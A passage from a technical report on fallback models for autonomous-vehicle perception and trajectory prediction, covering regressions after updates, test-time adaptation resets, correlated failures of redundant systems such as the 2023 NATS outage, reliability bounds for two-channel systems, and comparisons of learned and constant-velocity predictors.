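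An average can also conceal a new model's poor performance on one kind of scene. Suppose a test set has 200 scenes with cyclists at night, of which the old model handles 180 and the new one 130, with 60 negative flips and 10 positive ones. A rollback is clearly worthwhile for those scenes, whatever the overall figures are. The operator should therefore count flips separately for each kind of scene and give more weight to a missed cyclist than to a van labelled as a truck. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds a further check by pointing out that an update can lose robustness, as well as accuracy, on samples the old model handled.

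When the versions disagree on the road, the car can't easily determine which one is right. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tend to have high estimated uncertainty, but not high enough to separate them clearly from other samples. Their figures come from photographs with one label each, so an operator needs to repeat the count on driving scenes and include objects that one version misses entirely.

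### Resets when the primary adapts

Many methods adjust the model on the road by making its predictions more confident, because there are no correct answers to learn from. This helps only if most of the predictions are right. *AcTTA* (2026) notes that long-term adaptation has no explicit way to recover once the model fits temporary conditions too closely.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested how long adaptation keeps working. Each run had 7.5 million images with two kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, one fading out as the other grew stronger. They kept the difficulty of each run constant for the unadapted model, so a falling score meant that the adaptation was failing. They compared published methods with simply restoring the original weights after every 1,000 updates.

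| Method | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen original | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent, which increases confidence | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA, which also stays near the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| Periodic reset | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

All the leading methods except EATA eventually did worse than the frozen model, and EATA also fell below it when Press and colleagues used a different network architecture. Periodic resets matched or beat every method.

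This is strong evidence for storing the original weights, but not for using them all the time. On the medium runs, the model that adapted and reset was more than twice as accurate as the one that stayed frozen. If the primary model has adapted to fog and then fails for another reason, the frozen fallback has to operate in fog without that adaptation.

Later work has improved the timing of the resets. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) resets the model when its predictions are more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, and more of them when the concentration is worse. On the hard runs, this raised accuracy to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for the same base method with periodic resets. When the corruptions changed at irregular intervals, periodic resets did slightly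 worse than no resets. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also resets when it detects drift, and gained two to three percentage points over resets at fixed intervals on the medium runs.

An unnecessary reset also seems to do little harm. In one of Lim and colleagues' experiments, lowering the threshold caused more unnecessary resets but improved accuracy. A car's reset trigger needs to allow for ordinary traffic, though, because consecutive road images contain mostly the same kinds of object. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) warns that this biases both the normalisation statistics and the adaptation itself.

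The frozen model can also serve as a teacher that guides the adapting one. Most methods instead use a slowly changing teacher, whose weights are a running average of the adapting model's weights. After *n* updates, the original weights make up a fraction β*ⁿ* of that average. With the usual β of 0.999, the fraction is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. A car updating ten times a second would reach 5,000 updates in just over eight minutes.

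Sójka and colleagues showed the effect by repeating a sequence of corrupted images 20 times. With one training objective, the model averaged 7.9% accuracy with a slowly changing teacher and 31.3% with a frozen one, while a model that never adapted averaged 18.0%. Across 40 combinations of method, dataset and batch size, the original methods fell at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 cases, and the versions with a frozen teacher did so in three. *DESA-TTA* (2026) likewise found that tying an object detector to its original version kept adaptation stable in fog and other difficult driving scenes. But a frozen teacher also limits what the model can learn. In one test where CoTTA, a widely used method, had been working well, freezing the teacher reduced its accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%.

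The evidence on resets is mixed. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) presents a method, PeTTA, that beat periodic resets on four image datasets at every reset interval tried. But in Lim and colleagues' tests, PeTTA reached only 22.6% on the medium runs, while several other methods with periodic resets reached about 40%. The ranking depends heavily on the benchmark, and all these results are for classifying images, not for finding objects in traffic.

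### When adaptation beats the frozen model

Adaptation works better when the correct answer later becomes available. A network that predicts where other road users will go can be updated a few seconds later, using the difference between their predicted and actual paths. In *T4P*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on one driving dataset and tested them on another. Adaptation cut the average error of the best of six predicted paths from 0.96 m to 0.42 m for predictions 3 s ahead, and from 0.97 m to 0.77 m for predictions 6 s ahead.

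An object detector, by contrast, gets no later correction when it misses a pedestrian, because no track of that pedestrian appears. Park and colleagues' method also depends on accurate tracks, so a failing perception system would give it bad data.

Fang and colleagues use a similar signal to adapt the whole driving network. Their method checks whether the network's earlier plan matches the car's actual movement, and rolls back any update that makes the match worse. Under severe image noise, adaptation recovered an average of 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed an average of 30% of the increase in collisions. The accuracy figure is inflated because one of the six networks had lost almost no accuracy and regained 95% of that small loss. Without that network, the average is 25%.

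Discarding bad updates mattered most for collisions. On UniAD, the largest network, the full method undid 35% of the increase in collisions, but without this check the adapted network collided slightly more often than the frozen one. The check can't catch every failure, since a car may follow its planned path exactly while failing to detect a pedestrian beside it. Fang and colleagues restored the original parameters at the end of each recorded scene, so the main results don't show what happens over a full day of driving.

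### How a frozen model ages

A frozen model stays the same while the streets, vehicles and sensors around it change. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) measured how the prediction error of four kinds of model changed with time since training on 32 datasets. Quality declined in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. Some models got worse gradually, some abruptly after a long stable period, and others became more erratic. Drift in the data did not fully explain the decline, because some models coped well with drifting data.

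The models in that study predicted numerical quantities, so the 91% is not an estimate for perception networks. The finding that models decline irregularly is more useful for a fallback. A good result six months ago is weak evidence of how a model will perform today, and in some cases the error fell again as the model aged. Seasons could have a similar effect, so a model stored in July may do badly in January and recover in spring.

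In Fang and colleagues' experiments, heavy artificial snow raised the collision rate of the unadapted UniAD model from 0.29% to 0.97%. Because the change was immediate, the increase measures the model's sensitivity to snow, not how its performance would decline over a winter.

Changing the sensor can make a stored model outdated. *FIND* (2026) reports that lidar detectors lose much of their accuracy when the number of laser beams or the location changes. Adaptation recovered part of the loss on average, but adapted detectors sometimes did worse than the original when the dataset was new and the data were also corrupted. An operator who fits a different lidar should therefore treat the stored model as unqualified until it passes its tests with the new sensor.

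### What engineers can prove about it

A proof about a frozen network stays valid as long as the package stays the same. Such a proof usually shows that for every input in a set *X*, the output lies in a permitted set *Y*. For example, *X* could be every version of one camera image of a pedestrian in which no pixel changes by more than 1%, and *Y* could be every output that includes the pedestrian.

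Teams that build tools for such proofs compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost and used standard file formats for networks and properties, so an assessor can ask for a proof in a form that more than one tool can check.

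Choosing *X* is harder. The proof for the geometric detector covers any upright obstacle above a certain height and within a certain distance, under stated conditions. Nobody has a comparable mathematical description of every image in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. A proof about small changes to recorded images covers only those images and close variants of them, even with a faster tool. A proof can rule out some kinds of instability in a frozen network, but evidence that the network will find pedestrians on a new street still has to come from testing.

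The proof also applies only to a particular model file. If the car's runtime uses lower numerical precision, the engineer has to show that the result still holds. An adapting network needs a new proof after every update. Fang and colleagues keep each update within a small range around a running average of past parameters, but that average moves, so the network can gradually leave any fixed range that an engineer has verified.

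### When to replace the stored model

A release should become the last-known-good model only when the next release replaces it as the primary, and only if it has driven enough hours by then without a serious failure. If it took both roles at once, the car would have two copies of the same model. For a target of at most one serious failure in 100,000 hours, the operator needs about 300,000 hours without one, which a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day collects in 30 days. If the next release comes sooner, the existing last-known-good model should remain the fallback.

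How many versions to keep depends on how long it takes to notice faults. If a new release comes every two weeks and a fault takes six weeks to notice, three more releases will have followed the faulty one, and the last good version will be four releases back. The operator should archive at least four earlier packages, although each car may carry only one. A parameter set that has adapted on the road should never become the stored model without offline tests against correct labels.

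Before promoting a release, the operator should run four sets of tests:

- the written degraded-mode requirement, with the package running on the car's own hardware;
- negative flips against the model it will replace, counted for each kind of scene;
- the interface with the current tracker and planner;
- recent recordings from every season, city and sensor version in service.

The flip test needs a limit set in advance. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a new model under such a limit, either zero or a small constant. In a car, the limit could be zero for missing pedestrians and cyclists in the path, and higher for confusing similar vehicles.

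The operator should also retest the stored model on recent recordings regularly, such as monthly, and whenever the planner, sensors, map format or operating area changes. If the model no longer meets the requirement, the operator should withdraw it whatever its age, even if that leaves only a simpler fallback.

Replaying old recordings is the cheapest of these tests, but it is limited to the views that were recorded. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied replay with AI models that operate desktop software by zooming in on parts of the screen. They gave a new model the views that an older one had selected. The replay underestimated the new model mainly where none of the old views contained the target, which happened in 4% to 18% of tasks. Driving recordings likewise contain only what the sensors saw on the path the car took. A model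 that would have braked earlier or kept farther from the parked vans would have had a different view of the pedestrian, so the operator also needs simulation or track tests for those scenes.

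## How often the primary and the fallback fail together

A car relies on its fallback only after the primary has failed, and the scenes in which that happens are not typical. A fallback that works in 99% of all scenes may work in a much smaller share of the scenes where the primary fails. Its overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often both will fail together.

Engineers often count such failures per demand, meaning per occasion on which a system must act correctly to prevent harm. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) treats a reactor's whole departure from safe operation, up to shutdown, as one demand, however many cycles the control program runs in that time. Likewise, the pedestrian stepping out is one demand on the example car. A detector that misses someone in one lidar scan will probably miss them in the next, so the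 54 scans taken during the gentler stop are not 54 separate chances to succeed.

### Why the probabilities do not multiply

Suppose the primary and the fallback each fail on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million.

Now suppose that 1% of demands are hard, such as pedestrians in dark clothing on a wet night. Each model fails on 10% of the hard demands and on none of the others, so each still fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if the models fail independently of each other on the hard demands, both fail on 1% of those, or one in 10,000 of all demands. That is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent across all demands. The primary fails only on hard demands, so when it fails, the fallback also fails 10% of the time instead of 0.1%.

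Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. Let θ_A and θ_B be the probabilities that components A and B fail on a particular demand, and *p*_A and *p*_B their averages over all demands. Then:

P(both fail) = *p*_A·*p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both components. In the example it is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost the entire probability of a joint failure. The covariance is negative when demands that are hard for one component tend to be easy for the other. Engineers hope for this when they pair a camera with a radar, which still works in fog.

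### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and determines whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each of the 27 programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases, and all of them then ran on the same million additional cases. Another program, which had already passed several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

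The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The amount of overlap depended heavily on the pair:

| Versions | Failures of each | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
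|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 9 and 20 | 53 and 936 | 0.05 | 0 |

Version 20 would be useless as a fallback for version 8, because it failed every time version 8 did. With the roles reversed, version 8 would fail in 35% of the cases where version 20 failed. An engineer therefore needs to measure the overlap for the specific pair being considered, with each version in its intended role.

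Some joint failures came from the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This fault made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37 of the same tests. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programmers from both universities, so studying at the same university wasn't necessary for making the same mistake.

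The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs and doesn't make multiple versions useless. But *Mitigating potential deviations* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov) reports that later experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others also found that failures were not independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent the faults that cause joint failures. This is discouraging for a frozen model, which is usually built by the same team as the primary, with many of the same tools and data.

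### Overlap between neural networks

Successive versions of a neural network can share most of their errors. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, the old image classifier also made 81% of the new one's errors.

Using a different sensor reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their counts give the following rates:

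| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Share of camera misses that lidar also misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 58% |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 28% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 46% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 57% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 76% |
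| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% | 64% |
| Bicycles | 64.5% | 60.2% | 38.8% | 46.0% | 71% |

Distance explains part of the overlap, since far objects are hard for both sensors to detect, but at every distance the detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their failures were independent. The pedestrian in the example steps out about 20 m ahead of the car. At that range, the lidar detector missed almost half of the objects that the camera detector missed.

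These figures overstate the danger. An object counted as missed unless the detector reported it with fairly high confidence and a box that overlapped the labelled one well enough, so a rough detection that would have made a car brake could still count as a miss. Many of the objects were also far away or partly hidden. The table is good evidence that misses are correlated across sensors, but it doesn't give the rate of joint failures that would cause a collision.

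Improving both models may not reduce the overlap either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than by chance. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), choosing a model from a different family barely reduced the shared error.

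The size of the effect may be different for finding pedestrians than for answering questions. If perception networks follow the same trend, each new release will fail less often, but the fallback will be less likely to handle the failures that remain. A monitor that looks for disagreement between two versions will also miss the failure when both make the same mistake.

### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

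Two copies of the same software share every error in its logic. NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, had a primary and a backup system for processing flight plans. Both stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving the same plan.

The system had to extract the part of each route that crossed UK airspace. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, explains how this failed for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software looked for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. It then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL, and found DVL in the plan. But that entry referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering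 it.

The primary system treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, applied the same logic and disconnected itself too. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the 800 typical of a busy period. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, although NATS found that it caused no safety incidents.

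The primary and backup systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. According to the CAA review, NATS and the manufacturer said the backup was mainly meant to cover failures of hardware and of connections to other systems. The backup offered no protection against an input that the shared software could not process. NATS's design document described how to handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer missed that logic when writing the program.

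The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without causing a delay. That record was good evidence that the primary rarely failed, but it didn't show what the backup would do when the primary failed. The slow manual process was the fallback that worked, because it didn't depend on the faulty program.

This failure occurred in flight-plan processing, but the same mechanism applies to perception. If a car runs two copies of the same network on the same sensor data, a scene that causes one to fail will cause the other to fail too. A frozen model differs somewhat from the primary, so it will handle some of those scenes correctly. Perception has the further disadvantage that a network usually continues as normal after missing a pedestrian, whereas the flight-plan software stopped when it detected an impossible route.

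During the recovery, the plan stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and stopped again. Similarly, restarting a car's perception software will not help if the scene that caused the failure is still in front of the sensors.

### A bound that does not need independence

Littlewood and Rushby show that under one condition an engineer can multiply two probabilities. Their method developed from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, and it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary was hard-wired and much simpler.

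Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a demand. Let *p*_B now be the probability that B is not perfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The proof has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is not perfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
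3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, so knowing which it is gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. The two probabilities therefore multiply.

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and the probability that B is imperfect is 1%, the system fails on at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of demands. The 1% is the probability that B can fail at all, not the rate at which it fails. If B is known to fail on 1% of demands, it is certainly imperfect, so *p*_B is 1 and the bound is just A's own failure rate.

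### What "perfect" means, and how sure anyone can be

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never have a critical failure. They avoid the word "correct" because correctness is judged against a detailed specification, which may be wrong. A formal proof can increase confidence that a channel is perfect, but only to the extent that the specification describes what safety requires. If a test reveals even one failure, the channel is not perfect and the developers have to replace it.

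An assessor doesn't know *p*_A or *p*_B exactly, and doubts about one can affect the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, for example, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* that some shared cause defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for *C*, which is also the limit UK nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. In the example, this doubles the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making B simpler or proving more about it cannot bring the bound below *C*. For a car, whose two channels may share sensors, a computer and a map, *C* could be much larger than for a reactor with separate protection systems.

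Zhao and colleagues describe a later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that needs only the assessor's beliefs about each probability separately, not about how the two are related. The resulting bound is more pessimistic.

They also address a problem with the idea of perfection itself. Successful tests can't distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails extremely rarely. In the worst case, even an unlimited number of successes doesn't increase confidence that a channel is perfect. They therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below a very small number ε. With *p*_B as the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

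P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

The term with ε doesn't include *p*_A, because B's few failures might all occur on demands where A fails too. In one of their examples, a reactor's protection system faces about 100 demands in its lifetime, and an ε of about 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failures. With the earlier values of *p*_A and *p*_B, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and almost all of it comes from ε. A fleet of cars would face far more demands. For a 99% chance of no failures in a million demands, ε must be about 10⁻⁸.

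A Kalman predictor can meet its specification and still predict wrongly, for example when the car ahead brakes hard. It is therefore imperfect under Littlewood and Rushby's definition, however well engineers have verified its code. This makes *p*_B equal to 1, so the bound provides no benefit.

The geometric detector is a better candidate, but the proof for its ground-removal step holds only under certain conditions, such as clear air. If one in ten of the primary's failures occurs outside those conditions, and the detector fails in all those cases, the system fails on 10⁻⁴ of demands, ten times the 10⁻⁵ in the example.

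### Adding the monitor

The bound suits a system in which both channels run all the time and either can stop the machine. Perception Simplex is close to this, because its geometric detector can trigger braking by itself. With a switched fallback, by contrast, a monitor must first detect that the primary has failed. The following formula is an original sketch for that case, not a published result:

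P(system fails) = *p*[(1 − *c*) + *c*·*q*]

Here *p* is the probability of a dangerous primary failure on a demand, *c* is the monitor's coverage, and *q* is the probability that the fallback also fails once the monitor has caught the primary's failure. The system fails either because the monitor misses the failure or because it catches it and the fallback fails too. With *p* = 10⁻³, the results are:

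| Coverage *c* | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.99 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.999 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Missed detections cause more failures than the fallback does whenever *q* is below (1 − *c*)/*c*, which is 0.11 for 90% coverage and 0.01 for 99%. With 90% coverage, even a fallback that never failed would leave a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, so reducing *q* from 0.01 to zero would barely lower it.

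If the fallback shares half of the primary's failures, raising the monitor's coverage from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the failure probability by only 8%. In the air traffic failure, the primary detected its own error, but the backup was certain to fail on the same flight plan. With *c* = 1 and *q* = 1, the formula gives *p*, the same failure probability as having no backup.

An engineer should estimate *c* and *q* separately for each type of primary failure. Suppose half of the primary's failures are software crashes, with *c* = 0.999 and *q* = 0.01, and half are misread unfamiliar scenes, with *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5. The system then fails on 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, and unfamiliar scenes account for 98% of these system failures. A team that tested the fallback only by deliberately crashing the primary would predict a failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 1/28 of the actual rate.

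The formula leaves out false alarms and failures of the switch itself. If the monitor switches to the fallback on one demand in 1,000 when the primary is working, and the fallback fails on 1% of those, the system failure probability rises by 10⁻⁵.

To estimate *q*, the operator can collect scenes in which the primary failed dangerously and the monitor caught it, then run the fallback on each. If the fallback succeeds in all of them, 29 independent scenes are enough to show with 95% confidence that *q* is below 0.1, and about 300 are enough for 0.01. If the primary fails on one demand in 1,000, collecting 300 failures takes at least 300,000 demands, though simulation can supply some of them.

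An engineer can test a modest claim, such as that the fallback copes with nine out of ten primary failures, but can't establish a much higher success rate by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The engineer therefore can't simply multiply the two failure rates to find how often both systems fail together.

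### The case for simple guards

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside. Testing can't provide enough confidence in a critical system unless engineers also understand how it works, and nobody understands a large network that well. A guard is a separate component that checks the system while it runs and intervenes when necessary. If the guard is simple enough to be possibly perfect, Littlewood and Rushby's bound applies, and the safety claim no longer depends on the network.

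*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain region of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, without either having to recognise anything.

A driverless car is harder to guard because the guard has to detect what is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may also need a learned model. A guard that checks the planned path against the primary's object list cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that list. Giving the guard its own learned perception helps, but its failures may overlap with the primary's, and Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate that the two fail independently.

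A guard without learned perception has other weaknesses. Simple emergency braking reacts late and abruptly, and it addresses only collisions ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. They still base the strongest safety claims on a simple, conventional backup, and they consider a diverse learned layer useful mainly because it reduces how often that backup has to act.

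The concession weakens the case for simple guards on a town street. Relying on a frozen model is no easier to justify as a result, because its limits are much harder to state in advance than a geometric detector's.

### A checklist of shared causes

Using several types of sensor protects against some shared failures but not all. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distance. But frozen images or delays can corrupt the data before the system combines the sensors' outputs. The software that processes sensor data can also be a single point of failure. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from one type of sensor data, in software that had no diverse backup.

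An assessor can check a proposed pair of primary and fallback for at least these shared causes:

| Shared cause | How it could disable both | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt covers the only lidar | Whether the fallback still works with each sensor unplugged |
| Power | A voltage dip restarts both computers | Whether they have separate supplies, fuses and wiring |
| Clock | A jump in time makes both reject current data as old | How each behaves when the clock jumps, drifts or stops |
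| Calibration | A knock to the sensor mount shifts every object sideways | Whether an independent measurement would reveal the shift |
| Training data | Neither model has seen a person lying in the road | How often both fail on rare scenes kept out of training |
| Map | Both treat a closed lane as open | Whether the fallback can stop safely without the map |
| Input parser | One malformed message crashes both | Whether each uses separate code to read its inputs |

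A geometric detector isn't trained on data, but its designers may have tuned its thresholds on the same recordings used to train the primary. The Kalman predictor needs one more row for the primary's last object list.

Engineers can test most of these items on a bench by removing, delaying or corrupting the shared input and recording whether the fallback still meets the degraded-mode requirement. For gaps in the training data and errors in the map, they need to run both components on the same difficult scenes and count joint failures. If they can't separate a shared item, they should estimate how often it fails and include that estimate in *C*.

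## Choosing a fallback, or an order of fallbacks

None of the three candidates can replace the primary after every kind of failure, so an engineer has to match them to the failures the car may face. Direct evidence exists for one part of this choice, how to extrapolate the motion of known objects. Researchers have often compared constant-velocity prediction, which is what a coasting Kalman filter does, with neural networks that have learned how road users move. In most of these tests, every predictor receives an accurate record of the object's past positions, so the results don't help an engineer decide how to find new objects.

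### Simple and learned predictors

For cars, learned predictors are better over several seconds. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (Gadzhiev and Morochko, 2026) compared constant velocity with a small recurrent network on 24,984 recorded scenes from American cities. Both methods predicted the next 6 s from only the object's own past motion. Over that time, the predicted positions were off by an average of 3.11 m for the network and 4.40 m for constant velocity. The network's advantage was about as large on straight paths as on turns. Gadzhiev and Morochko suggest that the network had learned how drivers typically slow down for junctions and pull away, but they did not test this.

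At shorter prediction times, learned predictors lose their advantage over simple estimators. *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (Chao, Haß and colleagues, 2026) found that, at an intersection in Munich, a Kalman filter was slightly better than a recurrent network at 1 s but worse from 2 s onwards. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a constant-velocity model also beat a learned predictor at 0.1 s. However, that test used simulated traffic, some of which moves at almost constant velocity. The learned predictor also gives positions only every 0.5 s, so its position at 0.1 s was interpolated.

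Tests on drones gave similar results. In *Event-Only Drone Trajectory Forecasting with RPM-Modulated Kalman Filtering* (2026), every classical method beat the deep-learning ones on forecasts 0.4 and 0.8 s ahead. *Residual Kalman Dynamics for Event-Based UAV Forecasting* (2026) improved on a well-tuned Kalman filter by adding learned corrections to its acceleration. The example car can rely on a coasted track for only well under a second, so a learned motion model would add little.

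Pedestrians are different, because constant velocity predicts their motion well even over several seconds. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) compared predictors on five outdoor scenes, training the networks on four and testing them on the fifth. Over 4.8 s, constant velocity had an average error of 0.39 m, compared with 0.44 m for the best network that made a single prediction. The gap was widest in a scene where most people walked at right angles to the usual direction in the other four. A standard recurrent network had an error of 2.91 m there, compared with 0.27 m for constant velocity. The networks had learned the layout of the training scenes without being given a map.

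Gadzhiev and Morochko's network was also 8% worse than constant velocity for pedestrians, but 92% of the test cases were vehicles and the network wasn't given the object's type, so a network trained for pedestrians might do better. There was no clear difference between the network and constant velocity for cyclists and motorcyclists.

A learned predictor can also fail badly when the timing of its input changes, which is likely during a perception fault. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained a network on ten positions a second, then removed some of the positions and filled the gaps in different ways. The table gives the average error over 6 s:

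| Input | 5 positions a second | 2 a second | 1 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, gaps interpolated | 3.12 m | 3.47 m | 4.18 m |
| Network, last position repeated | 7.44 m | 14.89 m | 15.12 m |
| Network, gaps ignored | 17.26 m | 34.02 m | 38.19 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.47 m | 4.71 m | 5.09 m |

The network receives the distance between successive positions but not the time between them. Ignoring the gaps makes an object appear to move two to ten times faster than it does, while repeating the last position makes it appear to stop and then jump. A tracker that repeats old detections while waiting for new ones would create the same stop-and-jump pattern. Interpolation worked because the test always kept the most recent position, which the car lacks during an outage.

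### Predictors in unfamiliar places

*Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor with its own fallback. The main predictor is a transformer, a common type of neural network, and the backup assumes constant velocity. A second network, the router, selects the prediction it scores higher. Li and colleagues trained the router alongside the transformer so that its training data would include poor predictions from early in the transformer's training as well as better ones from later. They then tested the system on a driving dataset they had not used for training.

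| Method | Average error on Argoverse | Average error on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on the same dataset | 0.41 m | 0.75 m |
| Transformer trained on the other dataset | 6.85 m | 5.03 m |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 m | 6.57 m |
| Learned router | 3.05 m | 4.41 m |
| Switching when three transformers disagree | 4.19 m | 6.15 m |

On unfamiliar data, the transformer's error was about 17 times as large on Argoverse and 7 times as large on Waymo. Constant velocity did better than the transformer on Argoverse but worse on Waymo, possibly because more vehicles turn in the Waymo scenes. The scoring favoured the transformer because it counted only the closest of up to six paths the transformer predicted.

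The router helped more when predicting further ahead. On Argoverse, it reduced the transformer's error by 4.1% at 0.1 s and by 57.3% at 8 s. It also helped more when a larger share of the test data was unfamiliar. When all the data were familiar, it made the predictions slightly worse because it sometimes chose the wrong predictor.

Learned predictors did better in tests on other datasets. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, also trained on one dataset and tested on another. Four ordinary learned predictors had average errors of 0.75 to 1.36 m over 60 time steps. Two of the four used the same network designs as Li and colleagues, so the difference must come from the choice of datasets, the conversion between their formats or the training, rather than from newer networks.

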